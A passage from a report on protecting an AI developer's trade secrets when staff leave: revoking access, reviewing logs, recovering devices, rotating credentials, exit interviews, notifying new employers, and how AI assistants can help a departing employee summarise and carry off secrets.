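| Exit interview and written reminder | May reveal forgotten copies | Restates the duty of secrecy | Restates the duty of secrecy | Confirms the person may use it |
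| Notice to the new employer | Warns it not to accept them | Warns it not to ask | Little effect | Should leave it alone |
| Later follow-up | Can find late access | Rarely detects a leak | Confirms that the changes worked | No effect |

An employer can verify nearly everything in the column for files. For specific details that a departing employee remembers, the employer has to rely mainly on that person's honesty and on the steps it took months earlier to limit who knew them.

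### Signs before notice

In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to act before anyone resigns, by monitoring valuable employees more closely if they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may leave. Li's case fits this advice, because xAI alleges that he copied files on the day he received the last of the money for his shares.

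However, AI companies arrange share sales for large numbers of staff at once, and good researchers hear from recruiters all the time. Monitoring everyone who fits the description would mean monitoring much of the company. Unhappiness is not a reliable sign either, since Moore and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in only 23% of their 2011 cases, and in 10% of those that involved a larger scheme.

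It makes more sense to respond to what people do with files than to what they seem to be planning. If someone downloads the code for a project they have never worked on, the company has a reason to ask about it, whether or not that person has sold shares. Managers can also remove access whenever an employee changes projects, so there is less to remove when that employee resigns.

### Cutting access or keeping it

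When someone gives notice, the employer has to decide whether to let them keep working. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) describes both options. If the person keeps their access and the company reviews their activity more closely, they can hand over their work and leave with some dignity, but there is a risk that someone whose loyalty has already shifted will open sensitive files. Escorting them out at once removes that risk, but the company loses their remaining work and some goodwill, which a severance payment might partly restore.

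The US Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024) recommends assessing the risk of each dismissal and removing access accordingly. CISA's 2026 guide similarly advises employers to involve their technology and security staff in dismissals and not to let dismissed employees back into the building unescorted. The employer chooses the day of a dismissal, so it can close accounts while a manager is breaking the news, but an employee who resigns chooses the day and may have had weeks to prepare.

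On the day someone resigns, an AI developer could end their access to model weights, unpublished results and the chat channels where teams discuss them, but leave their email and the documents they need for the handover. The person would then learn little more during a two-week handover.

The rule should be the same for everyone, wherever they are going, because people then have less reason to hide their next job. OpenAI allegedly advised recruits from Apple to hide theirs.

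### Reviewing recent activity

CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends reviewing records from at least the 30 days before and after departure, and from 90 days if they exist. The company therefore has to keep every employee's logs for at least that long, since it doesn't know in advance who will resign. Moore and colleagues (2012) add that the person under review must not be able to alter the logs, and that the reviewer must be someone who will report what they find.

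A reviewer looks for unusual transfers, such as large downloads, messages to a competitor, or files sent to personal accounts. The data's owner should help interpret these transfers, because a security analyst may not know whether a researcher needed particular experiment results. The review can also produce a list of the secrets the departing employee read in the last few months. That list is useful even if the employee copied nothing, because it shows what they probably remember.

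One case in the CERT guide shows how a careful review can fail. When a research scientist at a chemical company announced his resignation, the company examined his laptop as standard procedure and then gave it back. The next day he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive. He said he considered them reference materials. The company confronted him within days and resolved the matter before his new employer received the documents, but it should have kept the laptop or removed the files before returning it.

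### Devices and personal copies

Gardner and colleagues recommend checking each returned laptop, phone and login device against an inventory, which requires a record of who has what. This is harder with remote workers, who may have to post their equipment back. The CISA guide now covers remote and hybrid work in more detail, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a laptop has not arrived by an agreed date, the company can lock it remotely, which might have limited what Liu allegedly did with the one he kept.

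An employer cannot simply search a departing employee's private phone or cloud account, so it has to ask what company material is there. Counihan and colleagues recommend a sworn certificate that the person has returned everything. But Li signed a certificate, and xAI says that because of it, the company let him leave without investigating. A false certificate can later help prove dishonesty in court, but the employer still needs to check the logs.

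An employer may recover more files by letting leavers declare them without fear than by threatening them. In the 2011 study, Moore and colleagues found that 37% of those who acted mostly alone had no particular plan for the information they took and only wanted it in case they ever needed it. Fewer than a quarter of that group tried to deceive their employer. Some of them might have admitted to having the files if someone had offered to sort through the files with them. An AI developer could give every leaver a week to declare old notebooks, chat messages and copied code, and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

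### Accounts and shared credentials

Governments differ in how quickly they require accounts to be closed. Alabama OIT's *Personnel Security Policy* (2025) gives state agencies three business days after notification. That is too long for an engineer who can access model weights. The CERT guide describes a technology director who used an administrator's account that nobody had removed to log in about a month after his dismissal and delete around 1,000 files.

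Gardner and colleagues tell employers to close all of a departing employee's accounts, including email, cloud services, remote access and backups. If the employee had special privileges, the employer should also change any shared passwords and the passwords for test accounts, network equipment and the accounts that software uses to run by itself. They also recommend removing the person from mailing lists and automatic alerts. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism service, similarly advises changing door codes after someone leaves.

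AI developers have an extra problem because their engineers run software agents that have their own access keys and work for hours or days. If an engineer leaves while the agents are running, the keys still work and there may be nobody watching what the agents do. The company should transfer each agent to a new owner or shut it down.

Someone should then try to log in with the closed accounts. Apple says a previously unknown fault let Liu reach its network storage after he left. A test from outside the network the day after his departure might have found that fault.

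### The exit interview and the reminder

ND-ISAC, a security association for US defence contractors, reproduces government guidance that exit interviews should make sure people understand the restrictions they will face as former employees. Gardner and colleagues recommend restating any agreements on secrecy and ownership. Debriefings of nuclear weapons workers have the same purpose, but criminal law backs the restrictions on those workers.

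A signature alone achieves little. In 44% of the cases in the 2011 study, the thief had signed an intellectual property agreement. Discussing specifics is more useful, because a researcher may not know whether the company considers a certain result secret. The interviewer should understand the work and be able to answer such questions.

The written reminder should describe secrets by category, such as "unpublished data mixtures", since a detailed list would itself be worth stealing. It should state what the person is free to do, including using their general skill, discussing published work and reporting dangers to the authorities. It should also name someone to contact with later questions. It should not add new promises or make vested shares depend on signing, as OpenAI's exit papers did.

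### A notice to the new employer

A former employer can write to the new employer to say that the person has confidentiality duties. Liability for acquiring a secret depends on what a company had reason to know, so a clear letter makes it harder for the new employer to claim it didn't know about those duties.

A letter to the new employer can also hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. A start-up threatened by a large company may withdraw the job offer to avoid a lawsuit, and the letter then works like a noncompete agreement. In California, the sender could be sued if the letter tried to keep the person out of the job. A fair notice is short, accuses nobody without evidence, and does not object to the job. The former employer should send the employee a copy and use the same text for everyone who held secrets of similar importance.

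### Follow-up

Gardner and colleagues suggest telling all remaining staff that a person has left, without saying why. Their sample message ends with "Please do not disclose confidential information to Joe Smith." This sounds unfriendly, but at Apple some staff allegedly kept asking Liu for help with their work for weeks after he left. A friendlier version could give the person's last day and say who has taken over their work.

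Colleagues are also the people most likely to notice a theft. In the 2011 study by Moore and colleagues, employees in non-technical jobs discovered 72% of the thefts for which the discoverer could be identified. In one case, former colleagues saw a slightly altered version of their own product at a trade show. A stolen training method is harder to recognise, but a recruiter may hear a candidate describe it, or a supplier may reveal the theft by sending an email to the wrong person.

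*PESEC-3* (2025), from Tasmania's Department of Premier and Cabinet, requires the Australian state's agencies to manage the "residual risk" that remains after someone leaves, and to share any security concerns. An AI developer should manage that risk by checking its own systems for another 90 days and updating its estimate of what competitors know, but it should not follow the person's private life or social media.

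### Keeping a recruit's old secrets out

Companies that lose researchers to competitors also hire from them. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to have new staff certify that they hold no secrets from a former employer. That is a sensible start, but a company can still be liable if a recruit who signed the certification uses stolen material at work.

The new employer's precautions should begin with the interview. It can tell candidates in the invitation to discuss only published work or to leave out confidential details, and interviewers can stop anyone who starts to reveal more. On the first day, the company can forbid new staff to connect old devices or personal cloud accounts to its systems. It should also name a lawyer outside the research team whom they can ask whether they may mention something, because asking their manager may reveal the secret.

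If the recruit's new project closely matches the old one, a few months on different work protects both sides. The team should also keep dated records of how it reached its own results. If the former employer sues, those records may be the best proof that the team had the idea first.

A company that is offered a competitor's secrets can report the offer. In a case from the CERT guide, an executive's assistant at a drinks company and two accomplices tried to sell its secrets to a competitor. The competitor told the authorities, and an undercover FBI investigation led to the arrest of all three.

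AI developers have another reason to be careful: if a model is trained on stolen data, removing the data's influence may be impossible. *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, discusses orders to destroy models trained on information their owners had no right to use. US regulators have obtained such orders in privacy cases. The firm does not cite one from a trade secret case, but a developer that has spent heavily on training has good reason to avoid the risk.

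### What AI tools change

In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer who had joined a rival start-up, Rumor. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that he planned his departure using Anthropic's chatbot Claude, on an account the company paid for. Dorsia also alleges that Claude warned him he would be "toast" if he took the company's confidential information, and that he ignored the warning.

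No court is known to have ruled on these claims. If genuine, the records could be strong evidence that he knew he was doing wrong, which is usually hard to prove and can increase damages. But it is lawful to plan to leave and to ask what one may take. Someone who asks a chatbot that question and follows careful advice creates a record in their own favour. Employers should tell staff plainly that the company can read conversations on work accounts, and people who need confidential advice should talk to a lawyer.

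AI tools can also make theft harder to detect. Quinn Emanuel warns that an employee can ask a company's AI assistant to summarise a secret, and that the summary may look nothing like the original documents. Software that looks for copies of known files may then miss it. If the company has been careless about permissions, the assistant may also find documents the employee would never have found alone. Some assistants build up a memory of a person's work, which the person may be able to transfer to another account when they leave.

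Quinn Emanuel sells legal services in this area and does not say how often such thefts happen. The risk is still plausible at an AI developer, where researchers use assistants all day. Reviewers should check the assistant's logs and look at the overall pattern of questions as well as large downloads. The company can also limit each assistant to documents that its user may already read, and turn off memory transfer. The firm adds that the provider may delete its records, so a company with real suspicions should quickly ask the provider to preserve them.

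A summary also makes it easier for a departing employee to take the contents of files away in memory. A researcher can remember far more of a one-page summary of a year's experiments than of the thousand pages behind it. No check on copying will detect that, so the company has to limit what the assistant will summarise and for whom.

### Writing former staff into a security requirement

Each of RAND's five security levels describes the strongest kind of attacker a company could probably stop. Insiders appear at the third level, with criminal gangs, but former staff are not a separate category. RAND's main measures for protecting algorithmic secrets apply to current staff. The 2025 versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks set no separate requirement for former staff, and no later version is known to have added one.

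This omission does little harm to the security of weights, because a person without an account has to break in like any other outsider, though a former security engineer would know where to start. The omission matters most for algorithmic secrets, which a former employee can reveal without touching the company's systems.

A security requirement should therefore assume that attackers know how the defences are laid out. Cryptographers have accepted a similar rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can change a key in minutes but may need years to redesign a data centre. Keeping the layout confidential still slows attackers down, but nothing important should depend on that secrecy.

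A short written requirement might read:

- The protection of model weights must withstand an attacker who knows everything a senior security engineer knew on their last day, but has no working credentials.
- On the day a person gives notice, the company ends their access to weights and listed secrets, whatever their next job.
- By the end of the last day, the company closes the person's accounts, changes every shared credential they knew, and tests that the old ones fail.
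- Each listed secret has an owner, a maximum number of people who may know it, and a date after which the company presumes that competitors know it too.
- The list of people who know a secret includes those who have left.
- The company reviews activity for 90 days before and after departure.
- Once a year, a test team attacks the defences with full knowledge of their design.

The first item would also solve the problem with the design basis threat, because it describes former insiders by what they know rather than by whether they still have access.

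The date depends partly on the size of the group. At the 80% two-year retention rate used earlier, a group of five has an even chance of losing someone within about 15 months, and a group of twenty has an even chance within about four months. The company can then add the length of any garden leave and a few months for a competitor to put the secret to use. It should choose an earlier date if others are working on the same problem.

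When the date arrives, the company should stop relying on the secret in its plans, and it may be able to let more of its own researchers use the method. It should not announce that the secret has lost its value, because a competitor's lawyers could quote that in court. For the same reason, the document should say clearly that the date is a planning assumption and that the duty of secrecy continues.

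### What the checks cost

Most people a review flags will be innocent. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 departing employees deliberately take files, and that a review flags nine of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of whom did nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but any check for something rare has this problem. So the first response to a flag should be a polite question, and only a few people should know about the flag.

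In 2012 Moore and colleagues warned that monitoring can damage trust and make hiring harder, especially if a company's terms are stricter than its competitors'. Gardner and colleagues argue that employers can reduce the risk by treating people well, and report that staff who feel supported are less likely to misbehave. This is only a correlation, but better management is worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent theft.

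Privacy law also lets DeepMind's London staff ask the company to erase personal data it no longer needs, so DeepMind should decide in advance how long to keep the results of an exit review.

Restricting who may know a secret slows research every day, whereas an exit review takes a few hours. A company should therefore list few secrets and remove them from the list on time. If it lists everything, researchers will either stop talking to each other or ignore the rules.

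Exit checks can also discourage people from reporting dangers. A reviewer who reads a leaver's messages may find some to a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist. The company should keep these from the leaver's managers and have someone independent decide whether the review may use them.

An example in the CERT guide shows how easily an employer can mistake a warning for an attack. A systems administrator told his managers about a security flaw in their email service, and they did nothing. Six months after resigning, he told 5,600 customers about the flaw, using an account the company had left open. Gardner and colleagues present this as an insider attack that drove the company out of business. The details match the case of Bret McDanel, whose conviction an appeals court overturned in 2003 after prosecutors conceded that it was wrong. The company could have avoided this by closing his account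 or by fixing the flaw when he first reported it.
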